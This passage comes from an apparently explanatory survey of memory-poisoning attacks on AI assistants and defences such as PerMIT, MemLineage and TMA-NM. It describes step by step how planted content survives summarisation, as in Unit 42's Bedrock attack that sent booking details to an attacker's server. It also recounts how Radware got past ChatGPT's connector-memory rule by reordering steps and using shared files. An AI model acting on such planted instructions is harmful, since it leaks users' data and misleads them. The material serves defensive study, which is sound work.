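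The comparison between warnings is less reliable than the overall finding that most people missed the deception. The paper describes three randomly assigned groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60, and it does not explain the difference. The overall finding holds under either count.

In the user relay, the assistant passes an attacker's claim to the user in good faith, like the invoice address in the Monday summary. If people rarely notice when an agent misleads them, most will pass such a claim on without suspicion. But Li and colleagues did not ask anyone to take content into a new conversation, and neither they nor Microsoft measured what share of users read attacker-written text, bring it back to the assistant and end up with it in memory.

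The study also gives some support for interrupting users, as a confirmation dialog that appears only in flagged sessions would, but the benefit depended on how easily participants could check the output. In a web search task, noticing rose from 9.8% with the disclaimer to 50% with the alert, and in a cover letter task from 6.3% to 40%. It rose only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task and from 7.9% to 15% in a travel booking task. A memory entry is one line and quick to read, but checking whether it is true, for instance whether a supplier really has changed its address, may take a phone call. Forty minutes is also too short to show whether people would stop reading such dialogs after some months.

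Participants who saw reminders or alerts and still missed the attack often reported more trust in the system afterwards. Some said the alerts made it seem well protected.

### PerMIT: typed text counts as the user's, pasted text does not

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Stony Brook University and Amazon's AWS AI Labs, makes the most thorough attempt to separate trusted from untrusted text within the user's own input. Its memory system trusts only what the user types and the exact text the user has approved on a confirmation screen. Anything the user pastes enters the store as untrusted, as do web pages, emails, files and the output of every tool.

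Unlike a write block, PerMIT allows untrusted text into memory, but the model that plans the work and calls tools never reads it. When a tool returns a web page, this protected model receives only an acknowledgement. When it searches the untrusted part of memory, it receives a handle that refers to the text without revealing it and looks the same whether or not the search found anything. A second model, the quarantined reader, can read the untrusted store and extract details such as a phone number or write a summary, but it can't call tools, and anything it writes back stays untrusted.

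To use the text a handle refers to, the system has to go through the gate. The gate shows the user the exact text, its source, their original instruction and the tool that would receive the text. If the user accepts, the system creates a new copy marked as confirmed for that one tool and leaves the untrusted original unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues give an example in which the assistant searches the web for a dentist and one of the results contains a planted instruction. The page goes into the untrusted store. In a later session, the user asks the assistant to email the dentist's number to their sister and types her address. The address needs no confirmation because the user typed it. The protected model has only a handle for the number, so the gate shows the user the text that would go into the email. If the reader extracted the phone number, the user accepts it. If it extracted the planted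 instruction, the user sees that instead and can refuse.

Pasted text and files follow the same path as the web page, and the protected model isn't told that the user pasted something. This prevents the pasted form of the relay more reliably than a write block with a paste rule would, because the pasted text gains no authority in any later session until someone approves its exact wording. It also slows ordinary work, since a user who pastes a letter and asks for advice on it has to approve the letter before the protected model can read it.

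The formal model has separate channels for typed and pasted user input, but none for a prompt pre-filled by a link. Under the stated rule that only typed text counts as the user's, the pre-filled text should go into the untrusted store, and an application could send it through the paste channel. If the application instead reports everything in the input field as typed once the user presses send, the system will trust the attacker's prompt completely.

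### The two guarantees

Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems about this design and checked the core of both proofs with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

Action Integrity is a theorem about sensitive tools, such as the one that sends email. In every possible run, under any attack, each value that reaches such a tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the same user approved for that tool. The theorem assumes that labels reflect where text came from, stored text never changes, the screen shows that text faithfully, and a user who accepts a value intends that exact value for that tool.

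Reasoning Integrity limits how untrusted content can affect the protected model's behaviour. It compares two runs, *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂, in which the user types the same things and the random choices are the same, but the untrusted content may differ in any way. Write DT for the complete record of what the system displayed and what the user decided, and Beh for everything the protected model did. Then

DT(*ρ*₁) = DT(*ρ*₂) implies Beh(*ρ*₁) = Beh(*ρ*₂).

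An attacker's content can therefore change what the assistant does only if it also changes something on the user's screen or in the user's decisions. This theorem holds even if the user approves things unwisely, but it assumes that the attack doesn't influence what the user types.

The paper states practical limits on both theorems. An approval covers a value and a tool, and it stays valid later, in other tasks and alongside other values. The guarantees don't cover timing or compromised system code. The Lean proof covers the single-user core of the formal model and can't show that a given product implements that model correctly.

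### What the tests found

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on the email benchmark built by Das and colleagues. They compared it with an undefended system, which they tested with several kinds of memory. For PerMIT, they varied what made the gate's decisions: a rule that accepts everything, an idealised user who always decides correctly, the assistant's own model, or one of two small verifier models.

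| Model | No defence, worst memory type | PerMIT, gate accepts everything | PerMIT, own model at the gate | Harmless requests that the own model rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| GLM-5 | 25% | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 14% |

The first three columns of figures are attack success rates. The column for a gate that accepts everything is the most relevant to a persuaded user, because it represents a person who approves whatever appears. Few attacks succeeded even then, so much of the protection seems to come from keeping the planted instruction away from the model that acts. Some attacks never reached the gate because the quarantined reader sometimes returned a clean value or declined.

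Small verifiers also let no attack through, but one of them rejected 32% of harmless requests when Kimi K2.5 was the main model. Each configuration had about twenty test cases, so one successful attack would raise the measured success rate by about five percentage points, and a result of zero is compatible with a true rate above 10%.

PerMIT also kept the assistant more useful than the write block did. The researchers scored seven kinds of everyday task and combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which falls to zero if any one kind fails completely. With an ideal user at the gate, PerMIT scored between 86 and 96 on the four models. The write block scored zero with every model and memory type they tried. The systems also searched memory differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

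In these runs the write block also stopped fewer attacks than Das and colleagues had reported. With two kinds of memory, 20% of attacks on GLM-5 still succeeded, compared with 5% or less in the original tests on other models. Jiang and colleagues do not explain those cases, but they traced failures of a related rule, which forbids emails from a flagged session, to a bug in the benchmark's code. The tool that searches the inbox updated one record of the flag, while the check on outgoing email read another. Anyone implementing a flag can make the same mistake.

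No people took part in these tests, and the researchers say human review effort still needs to be measured. PerMIT's rules address part of the user relay route, but its results on this benchmark don't show how well it handles relayed text, because the benchmark plants attacks only in incoming email.

### When many users approve the same thing

PerMIT has a second tier in which users share memories, so a user who is persuaded to approve an entry also affects others. Each approval counts as an endorsement. After endorsements from enough different people (ten in the tested settings), an entry becomes "community-confirmed", and later users can use it without approving it themselves. A rejection freezes the process and sends the entry to a panel of up to 31 reviewers, 20 of whom must accept it.

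Jiang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the chance that a poisoned entry gets through. Let *q* be the probability that an honest reviewer recognises the poison. With two attackers among the participants, one of them able to sit on the panel, the bound in the tested settings is

(1 − *q*)⁸ + P(at least 19 of 30 honest panellists accept).

For *q* = 0.6, the first term is below 0.1% and the second is about 0.8%, which gives the paper's upper bound of 0.896% per attempt. The rate stayed below this bound in five billion simulated attempts.

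The value of *q* is an assumption. If it were 0.25, the share of people who noticed deception under the strongest warning in the study by Li and colleagues, the first term would be about 10% and the second about 95%, so the bound would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing. That study tested a different task, and reviewers who see the exact text in front of them should do better than people absorbed in their work. Still, the community's safety depends on a human ability that no one has measured in this setting. Jiang and colleagues find that the risk rises when reviewers make the same mistakes, and a persuasive message that reaches thousands of people, like the summary buttons Microsoft found, would lead them to do so.

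### Retyped text

PerMIT protects less against retyped text than against pasted text. If the user pastes the supplier's new address, the gate shows it before any email goes there. If the user types it instead, the address passes without being shown, because it matches something the user typed. People are most likely to type short items by hand, such as names, phone numbers and addresses.

Both theorems still hold when the user relays the attacker's text. Action Integrity holds because the user did type the value. Reasoning Integrity compares only runs with identical typed input, so it doesn't cover an attack that changes what the user types. The relay breaks the paper's assumption that the user's typing is independent of the attack.

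A system could narrow the gap by comparing typed text with the untrusted text it has stored. PerMIT keeps such a store, but its rules accept a typed address without checking the store for a match. An exact comparison would suit addresses and account numbers, which are useful to an attacker only if every character is right. When the user typed the invoice address on Wednesday, the system could reply that the same address appeared in Monday's newsletter and ask whether to save it. Legitimate suppliers also send newsletters, so many of these questions would be unnecessary. The comparison would also miss claims that the user rephrased or heard on the phone.

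### Who may decide that content is trustworthy

Researchers who study information flow in computer programs faced a similar problem before AI assistants had memories. They label data as secret or public and as trusted or untrusted, and forbid untrusted data from affecting trusted data. Real programs need exceptions, such as declassification, which releases a secret on purpose, and endorsement, which marks an untrusted value as trusted. Approving a memory entry is an endorsement, a term Jiang and colleagues take from this literature.

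Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, proposed judging such exceptions by "attacker impact", the influence they give an attacker over trusted locations. In an assistant, the trusted location is the memory store, and the impact is the set of entries the attacker can cause to be written. A designer will want to prevent the attacker from influencing the approval, since that is the decision to trust the attacker's own content.

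*Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) informally defines two better-known conditions that come close to this principle. One is robust declassification, under which an attacker who interferes with a program can't learn more than one who only watches. The paper's example of a violation is the statement *p* := *u* × *s*, where *u* comes from the attacker, *s* is secret and *p* is public. By choosing 0 or 1 for *u*, the attacker decides whether *p* reveals *s*. A planted memory can act as *u*, for example when a stored address determines where the assistant sends the user's tax details.

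Under transparent endorsement, a program may endorse a value only if whoever supplied it can already read it. This stops people from altering something they can't read and having the altered version accepted, as when a bidder copies a rival's sealed bid and adds one to it. It does little against a relay, because attackers can read their own text.

The two conditions also conflict when a program needs both kinds of exception. According to *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017), endorsed data should be able to influence a program's later decisions, but then any endorsement gives an attacker some influence over what the program declassifies. The paper's solution lets endorsed data, but not data that is still untrusted, influence later exceptions. For memory, this means that once the user has approved the supplier's address, later emails may depend on it. The definition does not distinguish an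 approval the user gave for good reasons from one the attacker talked them into.

### Can a persuaded user meet the condition?

Taken strictly, the principle requires the user to make the same decision whatever the attacker writes. Only a user who approves everything or refuses everything could meet this requirement. A careful user cannot, because they rightly decide based on the content, accepting a correct phone number and refusing a planted instruction.

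A workable version lets the attacker influence the decision only through the displayed text, as Reasoning Integrity does. Reasoning Integrity would exclude the hidden question in Yair's attack on Gemini, because a faithful display would have had to show it. A good confirmation screen also has to show everything the model received. Chang and colleagues note that approval based on inspecting a source depends on whether the review interface shows that content, and that showing it doesn't guarantee the user will understand or reject it.

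A persuaded user can meet this weaker condition and still save what the attacker wanted. The screen shows the exact entry, and the user reads it and agrees. PerMIT's fourth assumption, that the user intends this value for this tool, is true. But the persuasion happened earlier, in an email or a phone call that isn't in any record of the display. A confirmation screen can therefore ensure that the user made the decision about that text, but not that the attacker had no part in the user's reasons. If the user retypes the attacker's text, there is no screen on which to reconsider.

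### The user's right to save what they choose

One could argue that none of this is a security failure, because the memory belongs to the user, who may put whatever they like into it, including things a stranger told them. Chang and colleagues make a related point about instructions. Suppose a document contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." An agent that obeys it has fallen for an injection if the user asked for a summary, but is following a legitimate command if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. By the same reasoning, a colleague's style guide becomes the user's own preference when the user pastes it and asks the assistant to follow it. An assistant that refused would be overruling its user based on a guess about where an idea came from.

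The reply is right about informed choices, but it doesn't cover someone who clicks a button for a summary, because they never asked to have a company stored as a trusted source. It only partly covers someone who pastes a long message after reading the first lines. In both cases the system can detect that the text came from elsewhere, and asking the user to confirm the exact memory entry respects their choice better than saving it silently.

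Users who were deceived into typing a false address did choose to save it, and the system has no evidence on which to refuse. But saving the address doesn't oblige the assistant to act on it later without asking. PerMIT already makes this distinction for pasted text, which a user can approve for the model to read without approving it for any sensitive tool. Typed text gets no such limit by default, although the paper's formal specification includes an optional mode that restricts typed values to particular tools. With such a limit, the assistant would save the invoice address on Wednesday without objection. A week later, when the user may have heard from the real supplier, it would show them the address and the attached bank statement together and ask before sending.

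## Paraphrase: the attacker's content is stored in the assistant's own words

Outside text can lose its untrusted mark when the assistant rewrites it, as well as when a user carries it into a new conversation. Suppose the assistant reads the supplier's newsletter and saves a note that the user sends this supplier's invoices to the new address. The memory store then lists the assistant as the author, and the entry contains no reference to the newsletter. Security researchers call this laundering, meaning any step after which attacker-influenced content is no longer marked as untrusted.

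*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the harm as an undeserved gain in authority. The agent reads outside text, *o*, and its memory writer, *C*, turns it into a memory, *m* = *C*(*o*). The memory may keep an address or a procedural step from that text but look like the user's history, an earlier preference or a confirmed way of working. In a later task, the agent may accept *m* as a reason to act, although *m* deserves no more authority than *o* had. The attack can therefore work even if a filter removes every explicit instruction. The invoice note, for example, contains only a statement that may be false, with no instruction to remove.

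### Where the rewriting happens

Outside text can turn into the assistant's own in several places:

- The assistant summarises a page and saves the summary or part of it.
- A trusted tool repeats the text. For example, the assistant sends a paragraph to an internal translation service, and the translation comes back as the output of a tool the developer trusts.
- An automatic process condenses the whole conversation, including the pages the assistant read, and the system saves the result.

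A session-long write block still stops paraphrased content if it covers every write path. Paraphrased content reaches memory when a path is unguarded, or when the system can't refuse the write because it needs the summary to continue working.

Rewriting also matters in a system with stored-entry scope, which saves the note on purpose and relies on its label. A label based on who wrote the note will be wrong, so the system needs to record what was in the assistant's context when it wrote the note.

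### Writes that no one requested

Compaction, the condensing of a long conversation, is the hardest write to guard. *Compaction Laundering* (2026), a study of coding agents, explains that an ordinary memory manager chooses what to store, so a designer can put a check there. A summariser has to process the entire context window, and it loses track of sources because it merges everything into one text. Every long session is compacted, so the problem also affects agents without a memory feature. The study traced planted content through the summary to actions that released agents carried out.

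A summary that only replaces the current session's history is not yet persistent memory. But some agents also save it to long-term memory at the same time, and a later extraction process may see only the summary, not the page it came from.

Dash and colleagues measured how often such automatic writes store an attacker's content. They ran the 3,240 attack cases in their benchmark, MPBench, on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes. After each session, they inspected the memory store and counted the attack as successful if the store contained the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it.

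| What the attack relied on | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| The summariser keeping planted text during compaction | 45.1% | 85.2% |
| A false fact that looked worth saving | 8.3% | 64.5% |
| A false record of a past success | 31.7% | 73.3% |
| A planted step in a task that the agent turned into a reusable procedure | Feature absent | 58.3% |

A plain command to save something succeeded 18.3% of the time on OpenClaw and 42.7% on Hermes, less often than the compaction attack on both systems. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference between the systems to design, as Hermes saves more readily and condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters.

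Both systems ran GPT-OSS-120B, so the rates may not carry over to other models. In the email, Slack and web cases, the test also gave the agent the attacker's text directly, in a block labelled as external, and told it to treat the text as untrusted. This is less realistic than having the agent fetch the text itself. The results still suggest that a label gives limited protection if the model only reads it, and that ordinary program code has to enforce it.

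Filters also did poorly on text without visible commands. Dash and colleagues tested four existing defences against prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as a guard, caught 84.4% of attacks with recognisable instructions but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts, past experiences or procedures. Adapting it to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate from 67.7% to 61.6%.

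### Unit 42's poisoned session summary

The most concrete public case of a poisoned automatic summary is *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The researchers built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for developers, and switched on its memory. When a session ends or times out, Bedrock has a language model summarise it, and the summary becomes part of the system instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

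The attack went as follows:

1. Someone persuaded the user to give the assistant a link, and the assistant fetched the page.
2. The assistant answered normally, and nothing odd appeared in the conversation.
3. At the end of the session, the summariser received the page together with the rest of the conversation and included the attacker's instructions in its summary.
4. Days later, the user came back to book a trip. The assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server through its web access tool.

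In general, attackers can make injected instructions survive summarising.

No one asked for a memory in this case, and the model never called a memory tool, so a check on that tool would not have stopped the write. An exposure flag could have helped only if the summarising step had checked it, but then a travel assistant that constantly reads websites would save very little. A summariser given only the user's messages would not have received the page's content.

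Unit 42 used Amazon's default templates but left Bedrock Guardrails, the platform's optional filter, switched off. Amazon responded that the filter's prompt-attack policy provides effective protection. Unit 42 agreed that the filter and a default pre-processing step can mitigate this particular attack, but stressed that the weakness lies in language models generally, not in Bedrock. The demonstration shows that injected content can reach memory this way in a real product with minimal protection. Unit 42 gives no success rate and reports no test with the filter on.

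### Comparing the note with its source

A system can try to catch laundering by comparing each new note with the untrusted text that the assistant has read. As with retyped text, this works for an address or an account number, but it works badly for a claim such as "this firm is the most reliable supplier", because a paraphrase may share no phrase with the original. Dash and colleagues had to use a second language model to decide whether a stored entry carried the planted instruction, and they checked a sample of its decisions by hand.

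Loosening the comparison to catch paraphrases can also flag an accurate summary of a harmless newsletter, because the summary resembles its source. Similarity can show that a note came from a page, but not whether the page was written to deceive. If compaction has already discarded the page, the system has nothing to compare the note with.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce, so a system can verify who wrote an entry and whether anyone has altered it since. If the assistant signs every note it saves, an outsider can't insert an entry in its name. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, tested signatures alone before adding their own protection. In their simulation, signatures stopped all planted entries from an unregistered writer but none in two other attacks, where the assistant had signed the entry itself.

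The signature was valid in those cases because the assistant had written the note, but a signature can't show where the note's content came from.

Ouyang and Hou then added a record of each entry's parents, the earlier entries and tool outputs in the assistant's context when it wrote the entry. In a simulated two-session test, the assistant summarised an outside document into memory, and the next session loaded only the summary. With signatures alone, the summary counted as trusted, had no recorded parent, and led to an unwanted email. With the parent recorded, the summary kept its external label, and the system refused to send the email.

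They repeated the test with live models. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex tried to send the email in 25% of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 20% of 10, while GPT-5.2 never did. With parents recorded, the email never went out. The samples are small, and the confidence interval for GPT-5.3-Codex's 0% result extends to 16%.

### Inheriting the label of everything in context

A system that records a note's possible parents must still decide which of them should affect the note's label. The cautious choice is to count all of them, so that the note takes the least trusted label of anything in the context when the assistant wrote it. The session label proposed by Das and colleagues does this by marking every entry written in a tainted session as tainted. Ouyang and Hou offer a similar option called Coarse, which counts every retrieved entry and every tool output in context as a full influence.

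This approach is strong because it doesn't rely on a model's judgment. The system's own records show that the newsletter was in the context window, and the wording of the note can't change those records.

Like the write block, labelling also catches harmless notes, such as a seat preference that the user mentions while the newsletter is in context. How much this matters depends on how the system uses the label. Ouyang and Hou let labelled notes inform answers and restrict only sensitive actions, such as sending money or email. This blocked nothing legitimate in four simulated everyday workflows, two of which used outside documents to answer questions.

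In their harder test, they put a trusted source, such as a bill, and untrusted text into the same context and then requested a sensitive action. A rule that refused any sensitive action in a mixed context allowed none of 13 legitimate requests. A more precise rule checked the source of each value, such as a payment's recipient and amount. It allowed 9 of the 13, sometimes by replacing the attacker's value with one from the trusted source, and blocked the attacker's value every time.

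*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* applies a similar refinement to the notes themselves. When a note mixes several sources, it limits the authority of each claim separately. The seat preference could then keep the user's authority while the invoice address stayed untrusted. But the system then has to judge which source each claim came from, which a blanket label avoids.

### Estimating which sources mattered

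The alternative is to estimate how much each parent influenced the note and ignore those with little influence. In MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou's system, a second language model can score this influence from 0 to 1, and the system then applies a threshold, *τ*.

Trust levels run from 0 to 3, and a higher number means less trust. Level 0 is trusted, 1 is derived from trusted content, 2 is derived from untrusted content, and 3 is external. For a new note *c* with possible parents *p*, where *w*(*p*, *c*) is the estimated influence of *p* on *c*, the rule is

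trust(*c*) = the highest trust(*p*) among parents with *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*.

If no parent exceeds the threshold, the note gets level 0, so the absence of evidence makes it trusted.

Ouyang and Hou prove that the untrusted label survives along any chain of notes in which every step exceeds the threshold. The protection is therefore only as good as the scores. To see where it breaks, they assumed that the score starts at 0.9 and falls by a factor of 0.7 with each rewriting. At step *k* the score is

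*w*ₖ = 0.9 × 0.7^(*k*−1).

Suppose the assistant writes a note based on the newsletter, then a second note based on the first, and so on. The table shows whether each note keeps its untrusted label.

| Step | Score | *τ* = 0.50 | *τ* = 0.30 | *τ* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 2 | 0.63 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 3 | 0.44 | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| 4 | 0.31 | Lost | Kept | Kept |
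| 5 | 0.22 | Lost | Lost | Kept |

With a threshold of 0.30, the fourth note keeps its label with a score of 0.31, and the fifth loses it with a score of 0.22. From then on, the content counts as trusted, and so does every later note based only on the fifth, however high its score. A threshold of 0.10 delays the loss until the eighth step, where the score is 0.07.

A higher threshold weakens the protection because it lets the system ignore more parents. Ouyang and Hou warn that a threshold chosen by testing a single summary will be too high for longer chains.

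Ouyang and Hou scripted these scores rather than measuring them. Each score compares a note only with the one before it, so a series of close paraphrases might score 0.9 every time, and a real judge might never lose the chain. A real judge might also give one low score early, which is enough to lose it. The judge must read the attacker's text to score it, so the attacker can try to influence the score through that text. Ouyang and Hou pass the text to the judge as quoted data and limit its length, but acknowledge that some risk remains.

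Two further simulated attacks got through with the default settings. In one, the system had no record of the untrusted parent. In the other, trusted parents had high scores while the untrusted one scored 0.20, below a threshold of 0.30.

Stricter settings closed both gaps. The first refuses sensitive actions based on notes that have no recorded parent, and the second counts any influence above zero. In the tests, the first also blocked legitimate requests in which a user directly asked the assistant to save an instruction, because the resulting notes have no parent either. The second comes close to inheriting every label, because it excludes only parents that the judge scores at exactly zero.

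In the simulations where MemLineage stopped all three attacks, it used the Coarse option, not the judge. The results support recording parents and inheriting their labels, but provide little evidence of how well a model estimates influence.

### TMA-NM's three laundering channels

Louck (2026) argues in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, a June preprint from Ariel University in Israel, that any defence based on text or derivation records has a basic flaw. Louck names three laundering channels. In self-summarisation, the agent rewrites untrusted content as its own note. In a trusted-tool echo, a trusted tool returns content that an attacker controls. In manufactured corroboration, the attacker plants the same claim in several places so that a system that counts agreement finds a consensus.

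Louck ranks content as untrusted, agent-written or trusted, and treats a defence *D* as a function that assigns one of these ranks to each memory *x*. The defence is malleable if some sequence of laundering steps, *t*, can raise the rank without real consent from the user or a trusted source:

*D*(*t*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*).

The first theorem states that a rule is malleable if it decides by reading a memory's content, or a derivation record that depends on that content. The proof is an example in which the agent stores untrusted content, paraphrases it, and acts on the paraphrase. The second theorem states that the security condition fails unless the system fixes each memory's origin when it writes the entry. The third states that recording origin this way is enough if rewriting can't change the record and only independent trusted sources or a fresh approval from the user can raise a memory's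 authority.

Louck's system, TMA-NM, follows these conditions. A monitor outside the language model records the channel through which each item arrived. An agent's note gets the least trusted label among its sources, and a tool's output gets the least trusted label among the inputs to that call. A tool counts as trusted only if it is on an approved list and all its inputs are trusted.

TMA-NM lets the agent store and recall untrusted content but checks consequential actions, such as payments, settings changes and outgoing data. If an untrusted memory supplied the recipient of a payment, it goes ahead only if two independent trusted sources confirm that recipient or the user approves this exact payment. The approval works once and expires if the recipient changes. Untrusted content can't be used to confirm itself, a condition Louck takes from the theory of transparent endorsement.

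### The model behind the theorems

Louck checked the theorems with TLC, a program that examines every state a model can reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirming sources. TLC found no violation of the security condition in any of the 3,270 reachable states when the monitor recorded origins.

A result for three slots may not hold for thousands, so Louck used TLC to verify that no single step can break the security condition, starting from every state that satisfies it. An argument by hand then extends this to any number of slots and sessions. Louck leaves a fully mechanised proof of the general case to future work.

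The model simplifies the hardest part, which is deciding which sources a paraphrased entry came from. In the model, paraphrasing changes an entry's text and derivation record but not its origin, so it can't affect a rule that looks only at origin. A real assistant writes a new entry instead of editing the old one, and the system has to work out the new entry's sources. Louck acknowledges that if an agent assembles an address from several untrusted fragments within its own context, and the fragments never pass through a tool call, the monitor may not connect the address to them. Treating everything in context as a source would close this gap, but it would also label entries with sources they didn't come from.

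### 68% and 0%

Louck compared TMA-NM with an undefended agent and three other types of defence on eight models. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Rule | What decides whether a memory can support an action | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Nothing | 84% | 68% |
| Trust score | Whether the text looks harmless or several memories agree | 0% | 68% |
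| Lineage | Whether a derivation record leads to an untrusted source | 0% | 47% |
| Single-session tracking | Labels within one session, with stored memory assumed clean | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | The recorded origin | 0% | 0% |

The trust score stopped every direct attack, but against laundered content it did no better than having no defence. In a separate test on three models, Louck had a language model rate each memory for maliciousness and varied the blocking threshold. Thresholds that allowed all legitimate actions also let through at least 25.9% of laundered attacks. The only threshold that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action.

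The lineage rule did well against false corroboration and badly against the other two channels, partly because it trusted a memory when the record of its origin was inconclusive. When Louck reversed this default on three models, the success rate of attacks through self-summarisation fell from 78% to zero, but that of attacks through a trusted tool stayed at 74%. The stricter default also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

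### How much the preprint establishes

The general argument is convincing. If rewriting can change the evidence a rule depends on, an attacker who can induce rewriting can change the rule's decision. MemLineage's own test results include an example in which a low influence score turns an untrusted note into a trusted one.

The comparison with other defences is weaker because Louck wrote both the attacks and the decision rules that stand in for rival systems. The 47% is therefore the result for a simplified lineage rule, not for MemLineage itself. In MemLineage's Coarse option, the derivation record depends on what was in context, so paraphrasing doesn't erase it. Ouyang and Hou found that the untrusted label survived all five rewriting steps they simulated, at every threshold below 1. The first theorem doesn't apply to this kind of record, which closely resembles TMA-NM's own rule.

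TMA-NM's zero in the main benchmark is also less surprising than it looks, because the monitor receives each item's origin from the channel and the tests mostly confirm that the code follows the rule. No attack succeeded in 192 attempts per channel, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. A test with Mem0, the framework that distils conversations into short facts, is more informative because Mem0 rewrote the entries as it saved them. TMA-NM kept the labels in a separate record, and attacks succeeded in none of its 96 test episodes, compared with 50% for the undefended agent. This test used only two attack scenarios.

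Louck, the preprint's only author, designed the theory, the defence and the benchmark. The code, data and model are public, so others can test TMA-NM against defences they configure themselves. Until someone does, the claim that TMA-NM outperforms existing systems depends on Louck's choices about how to represent those systems.

### False corroboration and the trusted channels

False corroboration can arise without any skill from the attacker. If an assistant summarises the same newsletter on three days, its memory may contain three notes that agree about the invoice address. A system that counts notes would treat them as confirmation, although all three came from one page. TMA-NM does not count untrusted items, and it requires the confirming sources to be independent, such as a company's supplier registry and its bank.

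Louck tested what happens when an attacker compromises trusted sources as well. Attacks never succeeded with one compromised source, but they succeeded in 67% of attempts with two independent ones. When the two sources shared an upstream data supplier, attacks also succeeded 67% of the time if the system only counted sources, but never if it recognised the connection. Requiring three sources to agree stopped the attacks that compromised two, but routine facts may not have three independent sources. When too few sources agree, TMA-NM asks the user.

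A trusted tool can also return outside text even when its input is trusted. A customer database, for example, may contain messages that strangers typed into a web form. The assistant searches it with a harmless query and receives the attacker's words from an approved tool. The rule about inputs doesn't cover this, so the developer has to keep such a database off the approved list or label the strangers' messages separately.

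TMA-NM also doesn't stop untrusted memories from influencing ordinary answers, where the agent takes no consequential action. For example, a planted preference for one supplier could still shape a recommendation, although the system shows where the memory came from.

Finally, Louck gives the highest trust rank to anything in the user's prompt, and the published rules do not distinguish typed text from pasted text. If the user copies the newsletter's address into a new conversation, TMA-NM records the address as the user's own and allows payments based on it without asking for confirmation.

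## Earlier memories: stored content carries the attack into a clean session

A session-long write block starts each conversation with the exposure flag unset, on the assumption that no outside content has reached the assistant yet. Persistent memory breaks this assumption because the assistant loads stored text before or with the user's first message, and some of that text may come from an attacker. None of the tools that set the flag has run, so the flag stays unset and the assistant can save new entries while the attacker's text influences what it writes.

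The write block that Das and colleagues tested has this weakness because calling one of the inbox tools sets its flag but retrieving a memory does not.

An attacker's entry can get into the memory store through a delayed trigger, a user relay, a paraphrase, or any write path the developer forgot to guard. It can also be older than the write block, since adding a block doesn't stop the assistant from loading memories it saved earlier.

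### Where the old text comes from

Saved memories are the obvious source of injected content in a clean session. If the assistant loads all of them every time, one bad entry is present in every clean session. If it loads only those that match the user's message, the entry usually appears only when the message is about a related subject.

Many assistants can also search past conversations, and a write block may not cover those searches. Suppose the user asks on Monday for a summary of the supplier's newsletter, and the block works, so the assistant saves nothing to memory. The transcript still contains the summary, including the new address for invoices. On Wednesday the user asks what the supplier wrote, and the assistant finds Monday's chat. The address is now in a clean session, where it looks like part of the user's own history, and the assistant may save it. To prevent this, the developer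 has to treat chat search as a tool that can return outside text, or store the flag for untrusted content with the transcript.

Agents that work on a user's computer often keep their instructions, profile and task notes in files that the system loads automatically. Zha and Wang (2026) point out in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* that writing to such a file effectively schedules it to be read later.

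The later session doesn't have to involve outside content. In a scenario from *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), a user gives an agent an outside source and asks a question about it, and the agent also stores a rule from the source. When the user later asks the agent to create a calendar event, it retrieves the rule and adds the attacker's account as an attendee, which reveals the event to the attacker. Creating an event doesn't involve reading untrusted content, so no tool call in that session would set a flag.

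### ChatGPT's rule on connectors and memory

The clearest case in a deployed product comes from *ZombieAgent*, a report by the security company Radware on several weaknesses in ChatGPT. OpenAI had already tried to stop outside content from being stored permanently in memory. According to Radware, ChatGPT could not use its Memory feature in a chat where it had used a connector, such as the link to the user's Gmail account, and could not open web addresses that an attacker had supplied through memory.

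The ban on using memory after a connector resembles a session-long write block, and is stricter in one respect, because it stops ChatGPT from using memory in any way. It should prevent a malicious email from planting an entry. Zvika Babo, a researcher at Radware, found two ways past it:

- ChatGPT could use memory first and a connector afterwards.
- A file that the user shared was not a connector, so instructions in the file could still create, change or delete memories.

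Babo combined the two. The user shared a file from an outsider, and ChatGPT stored two instructions from it in memory. One made ChatGPT open an email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and follow the instructions in it. The other made it save any sensitive information the user mentioned. In later chats, ChatGPT read its memory before opening the mailbox, which was the permitted order. Because the memory entry only pointed to the email, the attacker could change ChatGPT's instructions by sending a new email, without writing to memory again.

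Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. This works in later chats that use no connector, so a ban on combining connectors with memory can't prevent it.

Radware reported the problem on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports. Bugcrowd reproduced it within four days, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware says an improved version of the attack succeeded every time, but doesn't say how many times it was tried. It also doesn't describe the fix or explain how the instruction to save sensitive information could work in a chat where ChatGPT had already opened the mailbox. The rule, as Radware describes it, should have blocked that save.

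### Why the order and the list of sources matter

OpenAI's rule forbade one order of events and allowed the other:

connector, then memory: forbidden

memory, then connector: allowed

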